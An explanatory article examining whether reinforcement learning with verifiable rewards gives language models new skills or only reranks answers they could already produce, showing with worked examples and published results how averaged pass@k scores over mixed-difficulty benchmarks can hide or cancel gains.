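# The reranking illusion: how average scores can hide new skills in language models trained by reinforcement learning

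## Reinforcement learning, repeated sampling and the claim of reranking

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by letting it attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Developers use it heavily to make models better at mathematics and programming, and it clearly raises their scores. People disagree about whether the model learns to do things it could not do before, or only learns to give more reliably the correct answers it already produced now and then before the training. Researchers call the second possibility reranking, or sharpening.

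The main evidence for reranking is that the trained model scores higher when each model gets one attempt per problem, but the original often catches up or overtakes it when both get hundreds. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this reasoning can rest on a "reranking illusion", because "aggregate metrics on mixed-difficulty benchmarks can mask genuine skill acquisition". A model may learn a skill that shows only on hard problems, while a single average over easy and hard problems makes it look as if training had only reranked answers the original could already give.

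A good deal of money depends on who is right. Before reinforcement learning, a model is pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. If reinforcement learning only surfaces what pretraining put there, a developer who wants new abilities has to pay for a better pretrained model. If it can create abilities, the developer can get them by using more computing power for reinforcement learning, and the choice of training problems matters a lot. The answer also affects how far anyone can predict a trained model's abilities in advance. If training only reranks answers the original model could already produce, sampling that model a great many times would show the limit of what its trained successor can do, but if training builds new skills, the successor could exceed that limit.

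### Base models and samples

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks the next one at random according to those probabilities, so running the same problem twice usually gives two different answers. Each complete answer is called a sample. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random choice favours the most likely tokens, and a higher temperature gives more varied samples.

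For any one problem, a model has a success probability, p, which is the chance that a single sample is correct. A model with p = 0.2 on an algebra question solves it one time in five on average, so neither "can solve it" nor "cannot solve it" describes the model accurately.

"Base model" strictly means a model fresh from pretraining, but the literature on reranking uses the term more loosely, for the model before the reinforcement learning under study. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did much to spread the reranking view. Its mathematics experiments started from raw pretrained models, but its programming experiments started from models that had received further training. Yuan and colleagues started from a chat model they had fine-tuned themselves. The claim that "the base model could already do it" therefore refers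 to different kinds of model in different papers.

### Learning from right and wrong

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks each answer the model samples, either by comparing the final number with a known solution or by running tests on code. It gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training adjusts the model to raise the average reward. In the plain form of the method, the model sees no correct solutions and gets no line-by-line marks on its reasoning, so it has to learn how to solve problems from its own samples.

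The usual way of turning those ones and zeros into an adjustment is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced. GRPO draws a group of samples for the same problem and gives each one an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of sample i, and the mean and standard deviation run over the rewards in the group. Training makes the tokens of a sample with a positive advantage more probable and those of a sample with a negative advantage less probable. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage is entirely a matter of how a sample compares with its peers on the same prompt. With eight samples the arithmetic goes like this:

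| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Std | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | no signal |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no signal | – |

Training strongly reinforces a single lucky success among eight attempts, but a problem on which all eight fail contributes nothing to the update. Every reward then equals the mean, so every numerator is zero, and so is the standard deviation in the denominator. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe such a group as "silent", since it contains no successful attempt to imitate. One of the eight may have been a single arithmetic slip away from the right answer, but a 0/1 reward scores it the same as any other failure.

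If the samples are independent and each is correct with probability p, all G samples in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates this for groups of 16: about 18.5% of groups contain no correct answer at p = 0.1, and 2.8% at p = 0.2. For a much harder problem, with p = 0.001 and groups of eight, more than 99% of groups fail, and the trainer would have to return to the problem about 125 times, on average, to see one success.

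Bay and Yearick applied the same calculation to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts per problem. With groups of eight samples, 44% of the problems would give no signal. That figure includes easy problems on which all eight samples are right, so it overstates how many problems are too hard to give a signal. Still, 4% of the problems had no correct answer in any of the 64 attempts.

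*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups that give no training signal and samples other problems until the batch is full. Adding this step raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, from 42 to 50. The step works by avoiding wasted effort, but it still leaves problems on which every sample failed out of the batch. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints with a larger share of all-failed problems performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. This is to be expected, since weaker models fail more often anyway, and the correlation can't show how much of the harm comes from the missing signal.

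The zero-signal problem is a plausible mechanism for reranking. If training can reinforce only the correct answers that turn up in sampling, it will mostly strengthen what the model already does fairly often. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, call this a "rich-gets-richer" effect. They think it is largely what happens when training uses short answers, a narrow set of problems and only 0/1 rewards. In their earlier work, models trained this way rarely solved problems that the base model had failed to solve in many attempts.

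Such problems may still become solvable, because training on easier problems changes the same parameters that produce answers to the harder ones. Setlur and Kumar argue that if training rewards a model for chaining things it can already do (attempt a solution, check it, revise it), the chains can grow longer than any the base model would be likely to write. The first success on a hard problem may then come from a habit the model learned on other problems.

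### Counting success over many attempts

The standard measure in this debate is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, averaged over the problems of a benchmark. If each sample has probability p of solving a given problem, the chance for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With k = 1 this equals p, so pass@1 is average accuracy.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that set out the usual way of estimating pass@k, shows three programming problems on which the model Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to practically 1, 0.84 and 0.05. With a hundred, it is practically 1 for the first two problems and 0.39 for the third. Over the whole benchmark of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2%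 with a hundred.

In practice nobody knows p, so it has to come from samples. Drawing exactly k of them and checking for a success gives a very noisy result. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the correct ones, c, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample subsets that contain no correct answer. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and we want pass@3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three samples, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

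Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed rate into the formula for a known p gives an estimate that is too low on average. With an observed rate of 0.2, that estimate is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. The bias arises because the curve flattens as p rises, so underestimating p by some amount lowers the result more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it.

A high pass@k is of little use to someone who can't check the answers. When researchers drew 100 samples per problem from a variant of Codex, using the tests to choose a sample solved 77.5% of the problems, while choosing the one with the highest average token probability solved 44.5%. Yue and colleagues accept this, and use pass@k to measure which problems a model can solve at all.

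### Three things "reranking" can mean

Training merely reranks if it raises the probability of correct answers that the base model already produces, without adding solutions that the base model lacks. This definition is ambiguous because the base model could lack the answer, the reasoning or the knowledge.

The version about answers is the easiest to test. It holds that if the trained model solves a problem within a practical number of samples, say 256 or 1,024, the base model also solves it within that number. Yue and colleagues make a claim of this sort when they write that RLVR "does not enable the model to solve new problems". One difficulty is that a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A language model's wrong answers are not random guesses, but the risk is large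 enough that Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning by hand. Luck matters less in programming, since hardly any program passes a full set of tests by accident.

A stronger version of the claim is that every reasoning path the trained model takes to a correct answer is already among the paths the base model might take. Yue and colleagues also make this claim, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, averaged per token. But a text can have low perplexity and still be very improbable as a whole. A 1,000-token solution with a perplexity of only 1.5 has a probability of about 1 in 10^176, so the base model would almost certainly never repeat it word for word. This is also true of the base model's own answers, so the sensible test is to compare the perplexity of both models' texts under the base model.

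Even that comparison can miss a rare step that a solution depends on. Suppose the solution requires the model to stop and check a result, and the base model does this one time in a thousand. This step makes the base model a thousand times less likely to produce the whole solution, but it raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by less than 1%.

Another claim is that RLVR adds no new knowledge, meaning facts or single-step skills. This is rather plausible, because marking an answer right or wrong gives very little information about why it is right or wrong. Yuan and colleagues designed their experiment not to test this claim. Their model learned each single step before the reinforcement learning began, and then had to learn how to chain the steps. They count chaining as a new skill if it lets the model solve problems it previously could not. Someone could accept all their results and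 still say that the model learned nothing new. That seems a strained use of "new", since a person who knows how every chess piece moves still has to learn to play, but no experiment would settle a disagreement about what the word means.

One of these claims can be false while another is true. For example, a model might solve exactly the same problems as before with a method it had never used, or solve new problems using only knowledge it already had.

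### Why the number of samples has to be stated

Defenders of reranking can always say that the base model would have found the answer with enough samples, which is trivially true if k has no limit. Under ordinary sampling, a language model gives every token, and therefore every finite answer, a probability above zero, so pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. Yue and colleagues concede that, with an astronomically large k, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution. Yuan and colleagues make the same observation and stop at roughly 1,000 samples for that reason.

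If a model solves a problem with probability p per sample, it needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of at least one success. That is about 600 samples when p = 0.005 and three million when p = 0.000001. Suppose training raises p from one in a million to one in three. By a standard that allows unlimited samples, this is reranking, because the model could already produce the answer. For a user, though, the model has gone from failing at the problem to solving it.

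So a claim that a base model cannot solve a problem should state how many attempts the model was given. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a set of programming problems to test whether reinforcement learning can teach new strategies. They count a problem family as a failure for the base model when it has no success in a large, stated number of attempts. Even then, zero successes don't prove that p, the chance of success on each attempt, is zero, because a model with p = 0.003 will fail all of 1,000 attempts about 5% of the time.

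Sampling settings also affect the results. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one attempt and at 0.8 when it had a hundred. A base model that looks incapable at one temperature, or with a tight limit on answer length, may do better under other settings.

People still draw the reranking conclusion from very small differences. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a set of practical lessons, concludes from an experiment that cost about three dollars that "RL sharpens. It does not expand." After training, pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, or 40 and 38 out of 60, so the drop behind this conclusion may be only one or two problems. The scores are also averages, so on a 30-problem benchmark, a model that lost three problems and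 gained two would get the same score as one that lost one and gained none.

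## How an average over easy and hard problems hides a gain

Written out for a benchmark of N problems, pass@k is an average of one curve per problem:

pass@k = (1/N) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

where pᵢ is the model's success probability on problem i. Many different combinations of success probabilities give the same average, and the same increase in p is worth very different amounts on easy and hard problems.

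In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate that a small increase in p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, raises the problem's pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times that increase. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who wrote the Codex paper.) At k = 1 this factor is 1 for every problem, so progress on an easy problem counts as much as progress on a hard one. At k = 256 it is 256 for a problem with p = 0, about 20 for one with p = 0.01, and practically zero for one with p = 0.3, so pass@256 hardly changes when a model gets better at problems it already solves now and then.

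The shape of the curve therefore depends on which problems improved most. In *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), GRPO training flattened the pass@k curve on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. The fitted slope fell from 0.39 to 0.34 because easy problems improved more than hard ones. Two training rules that put more weight on hard problems gave slopes of 0.39 and 0.37. Reranking alone would be expected to flatten the curve, but the curve also flattens when all problems improve and the easy ones improve more.

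### Dilution

An invented benchmark has 100 problems. The base model has p = 0.3 on 90 of them and p = 0 on the other ten. Training raises p to 0.7 on the 90 easy problems and to 0.01 on the ten hard ones. The table gives pass@k in percent and the gaps (trained model minus base model) in percentage points.

| Samples (k) | Base | Trained | Overall gap | Gap on the 90 easy | Gap on the 10 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
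| 1 | 27.0 | 63.1 | 36.1 | 40.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 68.4 | 89.7 | 21.3 | 23.2 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 89.7 | 91.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 14.9 |
| 64 | 90.0 | 94.7 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 47.4 |
| 256 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 92.4 |

On the 90 easy problems, training only reranked answers the base model could already produce, since the base model solves nearly all of these problems within 16 samples. On the ten hard problems, which the base model could never have solved, the trained model's lead grows from 1 point at 1 sample to 92 points at 256. The average over all the problems hides this gain. The trained model's overall lead shrinks by three quarters between 1 and 256 samples, so someone who compared only the overall scores might well conclude that training had only reranked answers on the hard problems too.

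At k = 1, the easy problems account for 36.0 points of the trained model's 36.1-point lead, and that part of the lead has to disappear as k grows and the base model catches up. The trained model's lead on the hard problems grows, but they are only a tenth of the benchmark, so even a perfect result on them adds just 10 points to the average, which is too little to offset the loss on the easy problems.

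A full curve would give a clue to the gain, because the overall gap shrinks to 1.8 points around k = 16 and then widens again. An evaluation that stopped at 16 samples would miss this widening. An evaluation that went to 256 might also miss it if the benchmark had two such problems instead of ten, because the late gap would then be under 2 points.

Averaging over easy and hard problems can hide failures just as well as gains. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment with five models, each trained on one difficulty level of a mathematics dataset and tested on all five levels. The gap between a model and the one trained on the level being tested seemed to vanish in a single overall average, but it was still there in the results for each level.

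### Cancellation

In the dilution example, nothing got worse. In another invented benchmark of 100 problems, training raises p from 0.3 to 0.7 on 80 problems, lowers it from 0.02 to 0 on 12, and raises it from 0 to 0.1 on the other 8. With one sample per problem, the trained model scores 56.8% and the base model 24.2%. The curves cross at about 55 samples, and at 256 the trained model scores 88.0% and the base model 91.9%.

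Eight problems went from impossible to practically certain to be solved within 256 samples, even though the results show the crossing pattern that people usually take as the strongest sign of reranking. The trained model trails because twelve other problems went the opposite way.

The bookkeeping is simple. Give both models n samples per problem, and count a problem as solved if at least one sample is correct. An entry is a problem that only the trained model solves, and an exit is one that only the base model solves. Then

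change in solved problems = entries − exits

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, divides this by the number of problems to get the exact change in estimated pass@k at k = n. In the invented case it is 8 − 12 = −4 problems, or about 4 points. (The expected gap is 3.9, because the base model occasionally misses one of its twelve.)

A change in a published score shows only the difbetween the number of problems a model gained and the number it lost. In one of the runs by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, GRPO lowered pass@256 on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 46.7%, or from 16 solved problems to 14. The model could have lost two problems and gained none, or lost all 16 and gained 14 others. The second case is very unlikely, but the two percentages don't rule it out. Chen, Zheng and colleagues therefore argue that a falling pass@256 does not show that a model gained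 nothing, and they followed individual problems through training to check.

A score can hide no more entries than the number of problems the base model failed. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the same base model solved 96.2% within 256 samples. That left 19 unsolved, so no training method could have produced more than 19 entries there, which makes a benchmark like this a poor place to look for new abilities.

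An average score at k = 1 can also hide losses on hard problems. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models. One has p = 0.5 on every problem, while the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% at k = 1, but with ten samples the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the crossing curves in earlier studies to training that raises p towards 1 on some problems and lowers it on others.

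An average can also hide a gain in models that are not language models and were not trained by reinforcement learning. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports an example in a robot policy that learned from 200 demonstrations of a task. Each checkpoint attempted the task 32 times from each of 500 starting conditions. Late in training, the number of conditions with no successes rose, and so did the number with many successes.

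### Which problems get worse

If a trained model really does fall behind at large k, some problems must have become harder for it. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, sorts problems by the base model's success probability p and expects the losses among "boundary" problems. The base model solves these less than one time in ten but has more than a 40% chance of solving them at least once in 256 samples, which puts p between about 0.002 and 0.1. At p = 0.01, in 92% of training groups, all eight attempts fail and give no signal. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the model, and it may lose the rare correct solution before training reinforces it.

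Yang's measurements complicate this, because training can improve results on one problem and worsen them on another that started out equally hard. In one comparison, the base model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 samples each. The trained model, ProRL, solved one of them in 105 of 128 samples and the other in none. When the samples were split into two halves, both showed the same pattern, so this was not luck. A breakdown by difficulty therefore has the same weakness as the overall average, on a smaller scale. Gains and losses on problems at one level can cancel out, and only results for individual problems would show them.

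Across 1,060 competition problems, ProRL and another small model, DeepScaleR, each trailed their shared base model by about 2 points at 128 samples. In each case, Yang traces the loss to 33 problems, about 3% of the total, that the base model had solved and the trained model never did. Without those problems, the loss becomes a small gain. Removing them was bound to eliminate the loss, because they are all the exits, and by the identity above a model with no exits cannot trail at k = n. A better test removes the 33 hardest problems that the base model had solved, chosen without looking at the trained model's results. The crossing then remains, so difficulty alone does not explain the loss.

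On the lost problems, the trained models had mostly settled on one wrong answer, which made up more than half of their attempts. In half the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer.

Many crossings may not be real. For nine publicly available models at the usual limits on answer length, including four that Yue and colleagues had analysed, Yang tested whether the data supported both an early lead and a later deficit. Only one model passed, narrowly, and it failed once Yang corrected for the number of tests. This also follows from the identity, because the gap at large k comes from a few entries and exits. Drawing more samples on the same problems therefore reduces the uncertainty much less than adding problems does.

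The limit on answer length can by itself create or hide a crossing, because an answer cut off at the limit counts as wrong and base models tend to produce long, rambling answers. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 31% of the answers from DeepScaleR's base model were cut off, compared with 12% of DeepScaleR's, and the curves did not cross. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the curves crossed, with statistical support. On the 1,060 competition problems, both small models showed a statistically supported crossing at the longer limit, but two larger models did not.

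### Bottlenecks

A gain can also disappear inside a single problem. Suppose a problem requires two skills, such as setting up an equation and then solving it, and the model gets them right with probabilities a and b. If the two are independent, the success probability is

p = a × b

Say training raises a from 0.1 to 0.8. If b = 0.9, p goes from 0.09 to 0.72 and pass@1 rises by 63 points. If b = 0.01, p goes from 0.001 to 0.008 and pass@1 rises by only 0.7 points, even though the model has learned just as much.

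Taking more samples can reveal the gain, but not when b is very small. With b = 0.01, pass@256 climbs from 23% to 87%, but with b = 0.0001 it rises only from 0.3% to 2.0%, which is too small a change to notice on a benchmark of ordinary size. Yuan and colleagues give this as one reason to distrust benchmarks that mix skills, since an improvement in one skill can stay hidden if the problems also require another skill that is still weak.

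Sorting problems by difficulty does not reveal a gain in one skill when the other is still a bottleneck. Problems that need both skills stay in the hardest group, with scores near zero before and after training. To find the gain, you have to test the improved skill separately or read the failed solutions to see whether they now go wrong at a later point. You also can't tell from the success rate alone which skill improved, because an eightfold rise in p could come from a, from b, or from a smaller rise in each.

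The formula is a simplification because it treats skills as independent, which they rarely are. For example, a badly set up equation is often harder to solve. Wang and colleagues apply the same multiplication to long chains of steps, where small improvements in every step compound into a large overall improvement.

### What a widening gap does and does not show

A shrinking overall gap can hide a new skill, but a widening gap does not necessarily prove one. Yuan and colleagues call the widening gap in their own results "clear evidence of new skill acquisition". On problems that required a model to apply five functions in a row, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points at one sample to about 25 at 1,024.

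The trouble is that a gap can widen for a long time on a problem that the base model could already solve. Let p0 be the base model's success probability on one problem and p1 the trained model's, with p1 larger and both above zero. The gap at k samples is

(1 − p0)^k − (1 − p1)^k

It grows while the trained model is collecting its first successes, and shrinks once the base model starts to catch up. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the peak:

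k* = ln[ln(1 − p1) / ln(1 − p0)] / ln[(1 − p0) / (1 − p1)]

For a problem whose success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the gap peaks at about 1.4 samples, so it shrinks almost from the start. For one that rises from 0.0001 to 0.04, the gap peaks at about 148 samples. It grows from 4 points at one sample to 98 at the peak, and is still 90 points at 1,000 samples and 37 at 10,000. The base model could already solve this problem about once in every ten thousand attempts, but on a chart that ends at a few hundred samples, the ability looks completely new.

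The position of the peak depends much more on the trained model than on the base model. With p1 fixed at 0.04, lowering the base model's success rate a thousandfold, from one in a thousand to one in a million, moves the peak only from 93 samples to 260.

A widening gap on a problem does still show, by the formula, that the base model's own chance of having solved it is below 63%, and usually far below if training made a big difference. In the example where the gap peaks at 148, that chance is 1.5%. The base model is therefore rarely right at that budget, but it may still have had the skill.

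Counting the base model's successes doesn't fully resolve this issue, since zero successes don't prove that p is zero. If the model's success probability on each of the ten hard problems in the dilution example were 0.0001 instead of zero, there would still be about a 77% chance that it would fail all 256 samples on every one of them.

Someone who takes a shrinking gap as proof of reranking and a widening gap as proof of new skills could reach both conclusions from the same curve. In the small experiment in *What Broke & Why*, the trained model's lead more than doubled, to about 4.8 points between 4 and 16 samples, before it turned into the deficit at 64 samples.

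On a single problem, a shrinking gap is more conclusive than a growing one. If p0 were zero, the gap could only grow, so a shrinking gap proves that the base model can sometimes reach the answer. A shrinking average gap doesn't prove this for every problem in the average.

Even where the result holds, it may mean little, because with enough samples a model can guess the right answer by luck. Dragoi and colleagues tested probability problems with only 30 different answers among them, and the base model reached a perfect score with 8,192 samples. Guessing at random among 30 answers would solve more than 99.9% of the problems within 256 attempts.

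### Why this is not Simpson's paradox

An average can mislead about its parts, as in Simpson's paradox, where a comparison reverses when the data are split into groups. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) gives the example of a drug that looks beneficial overall but is harmful in every age group. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), one university department admits a larger share of both science and humanities applicants than another, but a smaller share of applicants overall.

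Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Department A admits 18 of 90 science applicants and 7 of 10 humanities applicants. Department B admits 1 of 10 in science and 54 of 90 in the humanities. A has the higher admission rate in both fields, 20% against 10% in science and 70% against 60% in the humanities. But A admits 25 of its 100 applicants overall and B admits 55, because most of A's applicants applied in science, where both departments turn most people down.

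The reversal depends on the two departments having different mixes of applicants. But a benchmark uses the same problems, with the same weights, for both models, so the overall gap between them is a weighted average of their gaps in each group. In the dilution example at k = 1, the overall gap is 0.9 × 40.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 36.1 points. If the trained model leads in every group, it also leads overall, whatever the weights.

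Dragoi and colleagues prove a stronger result, which does not require the trained model to be better on every problem. If, for every threshold between 0 and 1, the trained model's success probability reaches the threshold on at least as many problems as the base model's does, then its pass@k is at least as high at every k. The trained model can therefore do worse on some problems and still match or beat the base model at every k, provided its gains on other problems make up for the losses at every threshold.

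Dilution can therefore shrink a lead almost to nothing, but it can never turn it into a deficit. If a trained model truly falls behind at some k, training must have lowered its success probability on at least one problem. So readers can infer a loss from a crossing, unless it is due to noise or the length limit, but they can't infer how many problems the model gained.

Careless scoring could still produce Simpson's paradox. If an evaluator dropped every problem on which a model reached its output limit, instead of marking it wrong, each model would be scored on a different set of problems. A base model that often reached the limit on hard problems would then be scored on an easier set than the trained model, and it could have a higher average even if it did worse at every level of difficulty.

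## Mathematics benchmarks in 2025: the result that looked like reranking

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from several families of models. They repeatedly found that the trained model solved more problems with one sample per problem, but the base model solved more with hundreds. Their main charts show averages over whole benchmarks, so the reranking illusion could affect them. They also published results for individual problems, which partly address this concern.

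### Models and sampling

The base models for mathematics were Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1 8B. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that applied GRPO to the training problems of GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (school competition problems) and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues added two models known for strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The test problems included GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva (which has many physics questions) and the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

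Both models in a pair got the same prompt, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 16,384 tokens. They answered each problem 128 times on most benchmarks and 1,024 times on AIME. The prompts contained no worked examples, without which base models often write badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Some of the trained models' lead at one sample may therefore come from writing fewer such answers.

Yue and colleagues also used top-p sampling, which limits the model to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A solution that depends on an excluded token then has zero probability. This may hurt a trained model more than its base model, because the trained model usually concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. To see whether the loss of variety explained the crossing, they raised the trained model's temperature until its output was about as varied as the base model's.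 The trained model did slightly better than before but still fell behind the base model.

### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues report that on every mathematics benchmark, the base model caught up with the trained one after tens or hundreds of samples and then overtook it. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 samples. On AIME 2024, one of the two added models started nearly 30 points above its base model but still lost the lead. Tests of programming and of geometry problems with pictures gave similar curves. At the NeurIPS conference in late 2025, Yue and colleagues presented a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a much stronger model from the French lab Mistral, that also gave similar curves.

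Those comparisons mostly use models that other people had trained. Yue and colleagues also used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. They kept another 821 problems from the collection for testing. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
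|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the 821 test problems, pass@1 nearly tripled, but pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, from 567 problems solved to 525. Many reported crossings of pass@k curves are too small to trust, but this one is fairly solid. If gains and losses were equally likely, about 460 problems would have to switch between solved and unsolved before chance could plausibly explain a net loss of 42. The model even solved about 58 fewer problems out of 2,000 in its training set.

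Most of the gain in test pass@1 came in the first 150 steps (14.9 of 18.1 points), and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards (4.4 of 5.2 points). In those last 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems. The model seems to have overfit its training set, so the later losses may be due more to training for too long on 2,000 problems than to the limits of reinforcement learning.

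The early results also don't fully support the claim that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, the models trained with three of them scored slightly above the base model on the test problems at 256 samples, with 69.2%, 69.2% and 69.7%. These leads amount to one, one and five problems, so the results are effectively tied. A tie is consistent with reranking, but it does not show that the trained models lost any ability.

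The same measure can detect a large expansion. Yue and colleagues tested a model that had learned by distillation, which means training on solutions written by a stronger model. Its pass@k curve was well above its base model's throughout. So sampling an improved model many times doesn't automatically produce the crossing.

### Which problems the models solved

Yue and colleagues also looked at the distribution of success rates. On Minerva, training moved many problems from low success rates, such as 0.1 or 0.2, to rates near 1. It also increased the number of problems with no successes at all. Reranking with some losses would produce this pattern, but a histogram doesn't track individual problems, so problems entering and leaving the same bin can cancel out, as they do in an average.

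Lists of solved problems show whether the trained models solved any that the starting models did not. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its SimpleRL counterpart solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The list does not give a sample count, but the AIME curves used 1,024. For programming, Yue and colleagues listed results for about 50 of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of coding-contest questions. The starting model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and one other.

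The AIME average did not create a reranking illusion, because by this count there were no newly solved problems for it to hide. In the programming slice, the average hid one newly solved problem. Yue and colleagues checked the individual problems behind their averages, and the results mostly agreed with the averages.

The evidence is still limited. The base model had failed only seven AIME problems, so the trained model could have made at most seven entries. The two lists together contain one entry and eight exits, and a split at least that lopsided would occur about 4% of the time if both directions were equally likely. The lists support the claim that exits outnumbered entries, but not the broader claim that training adds no solvable problems. In their NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues said there are "very few" problems that only the trained model can solve, which fits their own programming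 list better than "none" does.

They published no such list for the 821 Omni-MATH test problems. The base model failed 254 of these, so the trained model could have gained many new ones. The net loss of 42 could be, say, 92 problems lost and 50 gained, so these results could still reflect a reranking illusion.

Which problems appear on the lists also depends on the number of samples. The AceReason-Nemotron paper had reported that its trained model solved four AIME 2024 problems on which the starting model failed all 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues kept sampling the starting model, which solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120, and they published correct reasoning for each. All four problems would therefore be on the list at 64 samples but not at 5,120, because the starting model could evidently solve them, though rarely.

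The perplexity test was meant to show the same thing for the reasoning itself. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME problems at random, took 16 answers to each from both models, and measured how probable they were under the base model. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the base model's perplexity range, so they resembled the answers the base model was most likely to write. But if the trained model had learned a new method on three of the 30 problems, a random draw of two would miss all three about 81% of the time. And as explained earlier, one rare step barely changes an average over a thousand tokens, even if the solution depends on it.

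### Lucky guesses

All these counts treat a problem as solved if its final answer is correct. A program that made 1,024 random guesses per problem would have the 64% chance of success worked out earlier, so it would solve about 19 of the 30 AIME problems, as many as the trained model solved.

Language models don't guess like that, but the comparison shows that a success at that sample count may mean very little. Luck may also favour the base model, because its answers are more varied and cover more of the possible numbers. In that case, some exits would be lucky guesses that the trained model no longer makes, and some problems that both models "solved" would really be entries, because only the trained model had a sound solution.

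Yue and colleagues had anticipated this. They pointed out that the curves also crossed in programming, where luck hardly matters, and on benchmarks whose answers include roots, fractions and formulas. They also read the reasoning on the problems where luck was most likely, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts.

On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems, and at least one solution was sound on 24 of them. The trained model also had 25, with sound reasoning on 23. For AIME, the researchers first tried to remove guessable problems. They repeatedly asked the base model for answers without any reasoning, and dropped a problem if some answers, but fewer than 5%, were correct. This removed 12 of the 30 problems, which suggests that correct guesses were common. The curves for the other 18 still crossed. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound solution to five of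 six problems (the researchers left out a seventh as ambiguous), and the trained model to four of six.

These checks make it hard to dismiss the base model's successes as luck in general. They also give no sign that the base model was luckier than the trained model, which had slightly more problems without a sound solution. But they cover only a handful of AIME problems, and Yue and colleagues report totals instead of naming the problems, so we can't tell whether the base model reasoned properly on the four problems that the trained model lost. On their project page, Yue and colleagues concede that pass@1024 can be noisy on AIME and say they are considering a comparison with random guessing.

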